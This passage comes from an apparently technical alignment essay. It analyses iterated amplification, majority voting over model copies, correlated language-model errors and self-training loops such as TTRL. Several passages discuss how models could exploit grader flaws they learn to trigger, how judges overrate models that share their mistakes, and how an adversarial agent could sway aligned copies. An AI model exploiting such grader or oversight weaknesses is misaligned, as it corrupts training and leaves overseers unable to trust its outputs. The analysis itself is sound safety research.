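For δ = 0.05%, the stable rate falls to 0.051% and the threshold rises to about 3.3%. A low stable rate exists for any δ up to 1/120, ten times the previous limit. The improvement comes from correcting failures before they combine. Christiano's implementation likewise put the vote just before the step that combines the agents.

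Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, relied on the same principle. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. They gave each move to a separate call of a small language model and repeated the call until one answer led by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and there is one wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

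pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

At an error rate of 0.1% per move, requiring a three-vote lead (k = 3) reduces errors to about one in a billion moves. With this lead, the system made every move correctly. The calculated cost grows exponentially with the number of moves each vote covers.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because every call received the strategy in its instructions and each position has one right move. But Meyerson and colleagues also tried voting inside a recursive system closer to amplification, in which agents split a multiplication into two simpler problems and vote on how to split it and how to combine the results. The system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones.

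### When copies fail together

The factor of ten in the map assumes that failures on different subquestions are independent. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) offers some support for this. It found no detectable pattern linking one model's errors across questions when the model drew its answers independently, but it did find one when all the questions shared a random seed or a set of worked examples.

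The vote needs a different kind of independence, between several copies answering the same question. Suppose that a small share ρ of failures are ones that all three teams have in common. The vote can't remove these, and the map becomes

e′ ≈ δ + 10ρe + 300e².

Even a few shared failures have a large effect at δ = 0.05%.

| Share of failures in common (ρ) | Stable failure rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
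| 0 | 0.061% | 0.27% |
| 1% | 0.074% | 0.23% |
| 2% | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| 3% | None | None |

Voting on each reply raises the largest tolerable share to about 7.5%. Above 10%, failures multiply in either arrangement, even if the human never fails.

Meyerson and colleagues ran their model twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, though, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than would be expected if errors were independent, and one move took 18 votes. Discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted removed many of these double errors, probably because the model tended to produce such answers when its reasoning had already gone wrong.

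On harder problems, most failures are shared. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight answers per problem from each of several open models. On a set of 500 math problems, voting removed only about a quarter of the errors. It would have removed nearly all of them if each answer had an independent 5% chance of being wrong. Counting the remaining three quarters as shared failures would put ρ at 0.75, far above the map's tolerance. This estimate is too pessimistic for amplification if the human can split questions into pieces as easy as a move in the puzzle, but nobody has shown that this works for most real questions.

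Other experiments give similar results. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), a model planned multistep workflows. When a wrong plan won the vote, the same plan won an independent repetition of the vote in 24 of 25 cases. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that the majority answer from three runs scored 77.4 on questions about videos, slightly below the 78.5 of a single call.

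Using different models wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would match 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions and the best single model on 91%, even though 98% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

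Distillation adds a problem that these tests don't measure. Christiano's e is the probability of drawing a bad agent, but in iterated amplification all the copies within a round are the same trained model. If training produces a bad model one time in a hundred, then one time in a hundred all three voters are bad and voting doesn't help. To get independent draws, the trainers would have to train three models separately, and even those might share mistakes because they learn from the same overseer.

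### Questions on which most copies fail

An average failure rate also does not show how failures are spread across questions. In each row of this table, a single copy fails 1% of the time on average.

| Where a single copy fails | Vote of three | Vote of very many copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time on every question | 0.03% | 0% |
| 10% of the time on a tenth of the questions | 0.28% | 0% |
| Always on 1% of the questions | 1% | 1% |
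| 80% of the time on 1.25% of the questions | 1.12% | 1.25% |

On the questions in the last row, voting makes failure more likely, and almost certain with enough votes. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves in general that whenever some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the probability that the right answer wins goes to zero as the number of votes grows.

A reader raised this objection under Christiano's post. Christiano's definition avoids it by requiring a benign policy to be benign on every input, so an agent that reliably fails on certain questions isn't close to benign. This makes the definition consistent but doesn't prevent such failures. Christiano treated them as a separate problem, *security amplification*, which aims to make inputs that cause failures harder to find. He proposed splitting up the input so that no copy sees a whole manipulative argument or dangerous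 phrase. He later added that this clearly can't work on its own.

### Recognizing a good answer

Even if failures are independent, majority voting only works when most copies give the same answer. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks at random from all 100. Three copies will give three different answers 97% of the time. If the copies with good answers cannot recognize each other's answers as good, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and no number of copies can bring the failure rate below 1%. Many ordinary requests are like this, such as asking for an opening line for a speech.

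This is why Christiano's agents approve proposals instead of counting identical ones. Let w be the probability that the bad proposal wins when one of the three is bad. The map then gains a linear term:

e′ ≈ δ + 30we + terms in e².

If the choice is random, w = 1/3 and failures grow tenfold each round, as they would without a vote. A low stable failure rate requires w below 1/30, so the two aligned agents must defeat the bad proposal more than 29 times out of 30.

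If they are less discerning, the system can vote in several layers. With w = 0.1, each layer leaves 30% of the failures. Two layers leave 9%, which just outweighs the tenfold increase from the ten subquestions. But every layer needs three times as many copies, and the agents spend time arguing about proposals that they could have spent on the problem. Christiano expected reliability amplification to cost some capability for this reason. If it cuts failures by a factor R and lowers capability by Δ, while capability amplification multiplies failures by R′ and raises capability by Δ′, the combination makes progress when

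Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

He thought it plausible but by no means certain that some procedure meets this condition.

Research on language models as judges gives reasons for doubt. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes are more like the judge's own, even after accounting for accuracy. These findings matter for amplification because the judge and the agent it judges are the same model. Voting on the judgments may not help. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), one model's accuracy at checking altered math solutions fell from 76% to 32% when a majority vote decided the final judgment.

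There may also be no good proposal to recognize. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports that when a vote over 16 responses was wrong, the right answer was among the responses only 43% of the time, so even a perfect judge could have corrected fewer than half of those votes.

Christiano's scheme also assumes that the agents have roughly balanced abilities. If the adversary is much smarter than the two aligned agents, it may persuade them, or steer them toward whichever of their own proposals has a flaw they can't see. In the worst case, one adversary is enough to make the group fail, so the vote triples the failure rate because any of the three agents could be an adversary.

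A task with many steps raises another difficulty, because three aligned agents might propose the first steps of three different plans. Choosing one commits the group to a plan that only the agent who proposed it fully understands, so the other two can't take over if that agent fails later. Christiano's answer is that the agents must first work out a shared plan that any of them could continue, which takes still more time.

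### Failures under reinforcement learning

All of this assumes that the model imitates the overseer, including its failures. Christiano remarked that reinforcement learning already has some reliability amplification built in. If the overseer fails 1% of the time, this changes the average reward by only about 0.01. Suppose the overseer normally rates a sensible plan at 0.9 and a disastrous one at 0, but when it fails, it rates the sensible plan at 0 and the disastrous one at 1. The average ratings are then 0.891 and 0.01, so a model that maximizes the average rating always chooses the sensible plan, while an imitator would choose the disastrous one 1% of the time.

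The protection is weaker when the normal ratings are close. If the overseer normally rates a good plan 0.80 and a subtly harmful one 0.795, the same 1% of failures changes their average ratings to 0.792 and 0.797, and the model learns the harmful plan. Christiano also noted that real training won't maximize the reward perfectly. Some chance of a bad decision may remain, and capability amplification can increase it.

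Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed a common form of reinforcement learning in which a grader accepts or rejects each answer and makes random mistakes. Let J be the probability that the grader accepts a good answer minus the probability that it accepts a bad one. A grader that errs 1% of the time in both directions has a J of 0.98. Always giving good answers and always giving bad ones are both fixed points. If J is positive, the first is stable, and training approaches it from any mixture of good and bad answers. If J is negative, the second is stable, and if J is zero, every mixture is a fixed point. Errors therefore slow learning but don't change where it ends, as long as the grader is better than chance. In practice, errors can also worsen the endpoint, though often only slightly. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), models learning to write programs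 peaked at scores of 0.89 to 0.91 when the grader made 5% to 15% errors of each kind, and at 0.78 when its verdicts were coin tosses.

These results hold only if the model can't influence the failures. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that random grading errors mostly slow learning, while wrong approvals that the model can learn to trigger may stall training or make it collapse, sometimes even if they are rare at first. Christiano's figure of 0.01 has the same limit, because an overseer might fail on 1% of answers overall but on every answer that contains a certain trick. The reward for those answers can be wrong by as much as 1, which is the kind of flaw that Wei Dai expected long training to exploit.

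### Möhn's failing overseers

Richard Möhn tried to measure how failures spread in a working system. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes his plan to adapt the 2018 algorithm of Christiano and colleagues from supervised learning to reinforcement learning, make the overseer fail on purpose and observe the effect on the overall failure rate. He wanted to find out whether iterated amplification needs an explicit reliability step. Christiano funded the project.

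Möhn's first experiments kept supervised learning and used a tiny model, easy tasks and little data, so that he could run them on his own computer and find mistakes quickly. He was encouraged that the model learned to be more reliable than the overseer that trained it. By his account, the other results either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because of his own mistakes and misunderstandings. He left alignment research in 2020. The project's list of documents includes an analysis of how to adapt the system to reinforcement learning, but no results from doing so.

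The encouraging result is plausible, since a student can filter out scattered errors in its teacher's answers. Suppose that the student reproduces only a share s of the overseer's failures. Without any voting, a round with ten subquestions then gives

e′ ≈ s(δ + 10e).

If s is below 0.1, the failure rate settles at sδ/(1 − 10s). For example, with s = 0.05 and δ = 0.05%, it settles at 0.005%, well below the human's own failure rate, and no explicit reliability step is necessary. With s = 0.5, the student fails half as often as its overseer in every round, yet failures still grow about fivefold per round. Möhn found that s was below 1 in a very small experiment, but amplification with ten subquestions would need s below 0.1.

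## Which fixed point training reaches

When several policies are stable, the one that training reaches depends on the starting policy, the random draws of the first few rounds and what the human contributes. These influences can conflict. For example, the starting policy may favour yes, an unlucky first sample may shift it towards no, and the human's own answers may shift it back towards yes.

### Patterns that repair themselves

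cousin_it's universal answer, a text that brainwashes its reader into repeating it, would probably spread badly through a tree of humans, because everyone has to copy it exactly. If one human in a hundred garbles it, and a garbled copy has no power over the next reader, it survives 500 levels less than 1% of the time.

A pattern can last much longer if it returns after breaking. Suppose a human who reads a gloomy reply writes a gloomy answer 99% of the time, so the pattern breaks as often as the universal answer does. If humans who read a neutral reply also write a gloomy answer 5% of the time, 83% of the answers in a long chain are gloomy.

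Critics of HCH call such a pattern an attractor, meaning a set of texts such that a human who reads one writes another from the same set. The texts can differ in every word, so small copying errors don't break the pattern. The most likely attractors therefore look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human habits rather than exact wordings with strange effects. Some could be good, since careful answers may encourage more careful answers. But a pattern lasts because of how people react to it, whether or not its reasoning is sound.

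Attractors can also pass down the tree through the questions. A human who receives a sad question may ask sad subquestions, and this can continue until someone asks nothing at all. On the way back up, the original question also shapes each answer, so a pattern survives each level only with some probability. If that probability is 95%, about half of all patterns disappear within 14 levels, so the size of this effect depends on the depth of the tree.

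One defense of HCH is that human research has the same problem. If a good enough imitation of researchers ends up in a strange attractor, then the researchers themselves would presumably have ended up there too, only more slowly. But HCH consists of copies of one person, who share the same weaknesses, and the copies pass on only short messages, while a real researcher keeps a whole memory. Both differences should make attractors stronger. Putting a group of people at each point in the tree would help with the shared weaknesses. So the defense is more convincing for a tree of varied people with long working periods than for HCH as Christiano defined it.

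Nobody has measured such patterns in a real tree of humans. Votes are easier to study, and they also correct deviations, because the majority overrules the copies that disagree.

### Five votes from a 60/40 policy

Suppose a human asks five copies the same yes/no question and correctly reports the majority. If each copy says yes with probability p, the human says yes with probability

T(p) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

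The fixed points are 0, ½ and 1. The slope at ½ is 1.875, so a small lead for either answer nearly doubles each round. If the model copies the vote's exact distribution, it converges to whichever answer starts with a majority. For example, a yes rate of 0.60 rises to 0.68, 0.81, 0.95 and then 0.999.

Now suppose the trainers hold one vote per round and the model memorizes the result. The five copies produce a majority for no 31.7% of the time. The next model then always says no, so every later vote is unanimous and the answer never changes. Almost a third of runs therefore end at no, the minority answer, even though the averaged dynamics end at yes.

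Recording more votes per round makes this less likely. In the table, the model starts at 0.60 and in each round copies the frequencies in the recorded votes.

| Votes recorded per round | Runs that end at "no" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31.7% |
| 3 | 27.6% |
| 10 | 15.2% |
| 100 | About 0.07% |

A short calculation explains these numbers. Near ½, each round multiplies the lead over ½ by 1.875 and then adds sampling noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√N, where N is the number of recorded votes. Later rounds also multiply the noise, but they have had one round fewer to do so for each round that it arrives late. Noise from round k therefore counts only 1/1.875ᵏ as much as the starting lead. Adding up the variances gives a total standard deviation of

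0.315/√N.

The minority answer wins if a normally distributed error of this size is larger than the starting lead, here 0.1. For N = 10, this gives a probability of 16%, close to the exact figure.

The first round accounts for 72% of the total variance and the first two for 92%. The outcome is usually locked in by the third or fourth round, well before the policy looks extreme, and the model may still give both answers at that point.

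Larger samples don't help the initial majority in this way when the human only relays, because nothing then enlarges its lead.

### What the human's own answers change

As in the three-copy vote, a human who sometimes answers alone moves the boundary between the two outcomes. Suppose the human ignores the five copies 20% of the time and then says yes with probability 0.7. The stable fixed points become 0.17 and 0.94, and the unstable one falls from 0.5 to about 0.42. A model that starts at 0.45 now climbs to 0.94, whereas without these answers it would have gone to "always no". If the human answers alone more than about 25.5% of the time, the lower fixed point disappears and training reaches the upper one from any starting policy.

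The human's answers matter most when the first model has no preference, as in the 2018 experiments. Suppose it starts at exactly ½, and the trainers record 1,000 answers per round. If the human answers alone 1% of the time, again saying yes in 70% of those cases, the copies' random errors mostly obscure the human's opinion, and about 41% of runs end on the "no" side, by the same approximation. If the human answers alone 10% of the time, fewer than 1% of runs end there. The trainers could get a similar result at the 1% rate by recording 100,000 answers per round.

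Having more copies vote protects the policy against occasional slips, but it protects an established mistake against the human's corrections just as well. Suppose the copies always give the wrong answer and the human always gives the right one when answering alone. With three copies, the model eventually recovers only if the human answers alone more than about 11% of the time. This threshold rises to about 16.5% with five copies and approaches 50% with a very large number.

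### Language models trained on their own votes

The closest large-scale analogue is a family of methods that train language models on their own majority votes. The best known is *test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL), from 2025. For each question, the model samples a group of answers. The most frequent answer serves as the label, since no correct answer is supplied, and the samples that match it earn a reward. An update then makes rewarded answers more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

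*PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) proves where the averaged version of this loop ends. Let r(y) be the probability that answer y wins a vote among samples from the current policy, with ties broken at random. Each round multiplies the probability of y by exp(r(y)/β) and then normalizes. A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the previous one.

Each round therefore changes the log ratio of two answers' probabilities by the difference in their chances of winning, divided by β. The initial favorite is always more likely to win than any other answer. The proof compares each possible set of votes with the set in which the two answers' counts are swapped. If the less common answer wins the original vote, the more common one wins the swapped vote, which is more probable. The favorite's lead therefore grows every round, and its probability converges to 1.

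With groups of five and β = 1, the probability of the favored answer in a 60/40 policy rises from 60% to 68%, 80% and then 91%, much as it does when the model copies the vote directly. The most common answer can win without a majority, so if three answers start at 40%, 35% and 25%, the first ends at 100%. The theorem requires a single most common answer at the start, and Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude the version with sampled rewards, which is the only version anyone can run in practice.

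The result also depends on which policy the update stays near. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, analyze a loop that keeps every new policy near the initial one. In the averaged version, the majority answer still can't lose its lead, but its probability doesn't approach 1 either. With β = 1, the 60/40 policy gives the majority answer a probability of 0.80 after one update and stays there. If the minority answer was correct, its probability falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and doesn't recover.

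They also bound the chance that sampling changes the favorite. With N samples per round, T rounds, K possible answers and an initial gap of δ between the two most common ones, this chance is at most

T(K − 1) exp(−Nδ²/2).

For a 60/40 policy with 32 samples per round and ten rounds, this bound is above 1, so it rules nothing out. A second bound applies to favorites that start above 50%. With the same number of samples and rounds, a favorite that starts at 75% remains the favorite throughout with at least 98% probability, but for one that starts at 60%, the bound guarantees only about 17%. The true probability is higher because an early win strengthens the favorite. Still, these bounds are reassuring only when the first model already has a clear preference.

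Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, find the unstable midpoint for the update rule most of these systems use, which measures each reward relative to the others in its group. They treat all wrong answers as a single answer and follow the expected update in continuous time. The model's probability of answering correctly then goes to 0 if it starts below 50% and to 1 if it starts above.

Collecting more samples therefore fixes only one of two kinds of error. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish votes that miss the model's most common answer from questions on which that answer is itself wrong. The chance of a miss shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. For a policy that gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, it falls from 32% with five votes to about 2% with 101.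 When the most common answer is wrong, extra votes make the wrong label more likely, and without outside information the trainers generally can't tell whether that answer is wrong.

Benchmarks show both outcomes. Yang and colleagues used TTRL to raise Qwen2.5-7B's average over seven tests of math, code and science from 50.4% to 54.9%. But when they trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one set of unlabeled problems, its average over four visual math tests fell from 51.9% to 48.0%. Kaya and colleagues found that TTRL had almost no effect on BAGEL-7B, a model that takes images as input and generates them. It gained 0.59% over 17 benchmarks, compared with 0.41% for taking a majority of 32 answers without training.

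### A race that ends early

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied the sampled version directly. They call a question locked in once one answer reaches 95% probability. In the question sets they kept training on for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the locked-in answer on any of the 1,792 locked-in questions.

If each answer has its own adjustable score, the calculation is similar to the one for five votes. When two answers start close together, the runner-up's chance of winning is the probability that a normally distributed error exceeds the initial gap. The error is proportional to the square root of the step size, so smaller steps favor the leader. In one simulated example with groups of eight, the runner-up won 30% of the runs. In 90% of the runs, the last change of leader came long before the typical run locked in.

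Actual networks behave differently, because all the answers depend on the same parameters. As the less common answers lose votes, the updates that lower their scores also change the scores of the two leaders. The leader that shares more parameters with the losing answers loses ground. This effect, which Hwang and colleagues call spillover, doesn't shrink with the step size. Small enough steps make the outcome nearly certain, but the winner may be the answer that started in second place. Chen and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that training updates each answer's probability directly.

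They tested this on 500 ten-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, using Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. Before training, they measured how strongly the answers' scores were coupled and simulated each run. The simulations predicted the outcomes with a mean squared error 0.057 to 0.084 lower than that of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. The formula without spillover matched the results only if the step size was 12 to 40 times its true value.

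Questions affect each other in the same way. The initial leader won on 68% of questions when 64 were trained together, close to the predicted 67%, and on 83% when each was trained alone. In amplification, the answer to the bridge question could therefore depend on which other questions are in the training set, even if no human ever consults their answers when answering it.

Hwang and colleagues tested only single-token answers from a fixed list. Their experiments don't show what happens with long written answers, which give a model more ways to change. Their simulation also ranked outcomes better than it estimated exact probabilities.

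### One more productive round

The theorems about single questions suggest that a model can never recover from a wrong favorite answer, but sharing parameters across questions sometimes allows it to. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, trained models on the reasoning behind a majority answer as well as on the answer. For each problem, the model writes 32 solutions. A frozen copy is then given one that reaches the majority answer, and scores every token of all 32. The model learns to match these scores without seeing the chosen solution.

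This is fairly close to a round of amplification and distillation, since the teacher is the same model with extra help. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on all five tests.

| Test | Single answer, before | Single answer, after | Majority of 32, before | Majority of 32, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 (math) | 66.0% | 76.5% | 83.1% | 85.5% |
| AIME 2024 (math) | 32.5% | 44.6% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
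| AIME 2025 (math) | 30.1% | 35.8% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 43.9% | 54.6% | 62.1% | 64.7% |
| MATH500 (math) | 89.3% | 91.2% | 95.4% | 95.2% |

Most of the gain came from the accuracy of single answers approaching that of the majority answer. The majority answer also became more accurate on four tests, which couldn't happen if training only reinforced the answer that was initially most common for each question. But these improvements are small, with a gain of one problem out of 30 on each AIME test and two out of 83 on AMC.

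Seeing the reasoning helped the teacher more than seeing the final answer. When the teacher saw only the majority's final answer, accuracy on AMC rose by 3.5 points instead of 10.5. A solution to a different problem helped about as much as the final answer alone.

A second round, with new solutions and a new teacher, added at most one point, and a third reversed the gain. When Gkountouras and colleagues let the teacher change along with the student, training collapsed within a few steps. These repeated rounds were preliminary experiments, but they suggest that one round can achieve most of the improvement available from a model's agreement with itself.

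Gkountouras and colleagues also sorted problems by the state of the initial vote, pooling 1,493 observations from several models and tests.

| Majority answer before training | Observations | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with under half the votes | 239 | +21.5 points |
| Right, with at least half the votes | 875 | +4.3 points |
| Wrong, with under half the votes | 338 | +2.6 points |
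| Wrong, with at least half the votes | 41 | −3.0 points |

So training on votes works well on average partly because confident wrong majorities are rare on these tests. On questions where people share a misconception, the bottom row could be much larger.

### When people choose which outputs to keep

A human can also influence the loop by choosing among the model's answers instead of writing any. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) analyzes a model that produces K candidates per round. A person picks one, usually but not always the most appealing, and the next model trains on the picks. People can differ in taste, and the same person can be inconsistent.

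If the loop uses no other data, it converges to the answers with the greatest appeal among those the starting policy can produce. Beyond limiting which answers are available, the starting policy affects only the proportions among answers with exactly equal appeal. Under a vote, however, the starting policy can determine which answer wins even if everyone would prefer the other one.

The disadvantage is that a tiny change in people's preferences can change the result completely. Suppose people see two candidates at a time and like "yes" and "no" equally. A policy that says "yes" 60% of the time will then keep doing so. If "no" becomes 1% more attractive, so that people choose it over "yes" 50.25% of the time, the "yes" rate falls to about 1% after a thousand rounds and then goes to zero. Zhao and colleagues prove that this instability is general when the model trains only on selected outputs.

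Mixing a fixed reference distribution, such as the original human data, into the training data removes the instability if the reference share exceeds 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of candidates. There is then exactly one fixed point, and every starting policy converges to it at a geometric rate. This is the same contraction condition as for amplification, with the reference data in place of the human's own answers and the candidates in place of the copies. The condition is demanding, since even with two candidates the reference has to make up more than half of the training data.

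In the example, a 60% share of reference data with a 60/40 split holds the yes rate at about 0.599, despite the slight preference for no. The policy is stable, but people's preferences have almost no influence on it. Smaller shares may also work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

These results apply to exact distributions. With a finite number of picks per round, drift can eliminate an answer before people's preferences can make it more common.

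### What the loops leave out

None of these loops contains a human who breaks a question into parts. TTRL gives the model the whole question many times, and the vote only identifies the most common answer. A human who wants to know whether 91 is prime can instead ask what 7 times 13 is. Even if four copies out of five would wrongly answer that 91 is prime, they may all get the multiplication right, and the human then knows that 91 is not prime, regardless of the first model's answer to the original question.

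In the toy tasks of Christiano and colleagues, lookups corrected wrong answers in a similar way. The more amplification works like this, the less the voting experiments apply to it. Those experiments apply best to questions that the human can't usefully divide, where the only option may be to ask several copies and report the majority answer.

TTRL rewards the policy for agreeing with the vote, whereas standard amplification trains it to imitate the overseer's answers. Without noise, both methods push the policy towards the favorite. But frequent misreports can move a policy trained by imitation to ½ even when they don't change which answer earns the highest average reward.

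The experiments therefore show that when a policy supervises itself, a small early lead grows, chance matters most at the start, and related questions influence each other. They can't show where HCH would settle, because that would depend on which subquestions real people ask, and none of these studies includes real people.

### Labels from outside the vote

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues train two models, each on the other's majority vote. If model A gives the right answer with probability a and model B with probability b, and the two learn at the same rate, both converge to the right answer when a + b is above 1 and to the wrong one when it is below 1.

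Suppose model A is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the other half, and model B has the opposite strengths. If each model trains on its own votes, it ends up right on only half of the questions. Training on each other's votes makes both models right on all of them, because 0.9 + 0.2 is above 1.

The exchange can also do harm. A model at 0.6 would reach the right answer by itself, but with a partner at 0.3 it reaches the wrong one, because the sum is only 0.9. The method helps on balance if the models that favor the right answer tend to favor it more strongly than the others favor the wrong one.

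This was usually the case in the experiments. When Qwen2.5-7B trained with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and one of the two saw reworded questions, Qwen averaged 58.3% over the seven tests, compared with 54.9% for TTRL and 57.9% for training on correct answers. TTRL's accuracy collapsed late in training, and both models that had learned from each other finished about 22 points ahead of it on MATH-500. The advantage remained when TTRL got the same total computation.

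The benefit seems to depend on differences between the partners. Before training, exactly one of two models from different families was right on 29% to 31% of problems, compared with 19% to 25% for two copies of the same model. Across twelve runs, pairs that agreed less at the end of training had gained more over TTRL. To get this benefit in iterated amplification, trainers would have to run a second, separate loop, ideally with a different human.

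Other remedies look for evidence within a single model. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model rewarded by majority vote can get full reward by answering "0" to every math problem. Its method rewards solutions whose intermediate steps already favor the final answer and penalizes those that waver until late. With this method, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 68.2% on MATH-500, better than two methods that used correct answers, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 51.2%, about the same as one of them. A consistently mistaken line of reasoning could still earn a high reward.

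Kaya and colleagues have their model invent similar problems instead of voting on the original question. The model chooses each answer first, then draws an image to match. Training on these problems and also showing them as examples raised BAGEL-7B's results by 7.2% on average, compared with 0.59% for TTRL. This works because drawing a picture with five apples is easier than counting the apples in a given picture. The same method could help amplification with any question that is easier to construct from a known answer than to answer.

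Wang and colleagues accept that they can't correct a wrong favorite and try to limit the damage from unlucky samples. Their method makes more cautious updates when the votes are split. In the 60/40 example, this reduces the influence of the first few draws, where most of the risk lies. The method matched or exceeded the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test.

On the ventilator question, a second model adds another opinion but does not correct the first. If two models favor opposite answers because they learned from people with different moral views, training each on the other's votes would make them agree on the answer favored by whichever model started out more confident.
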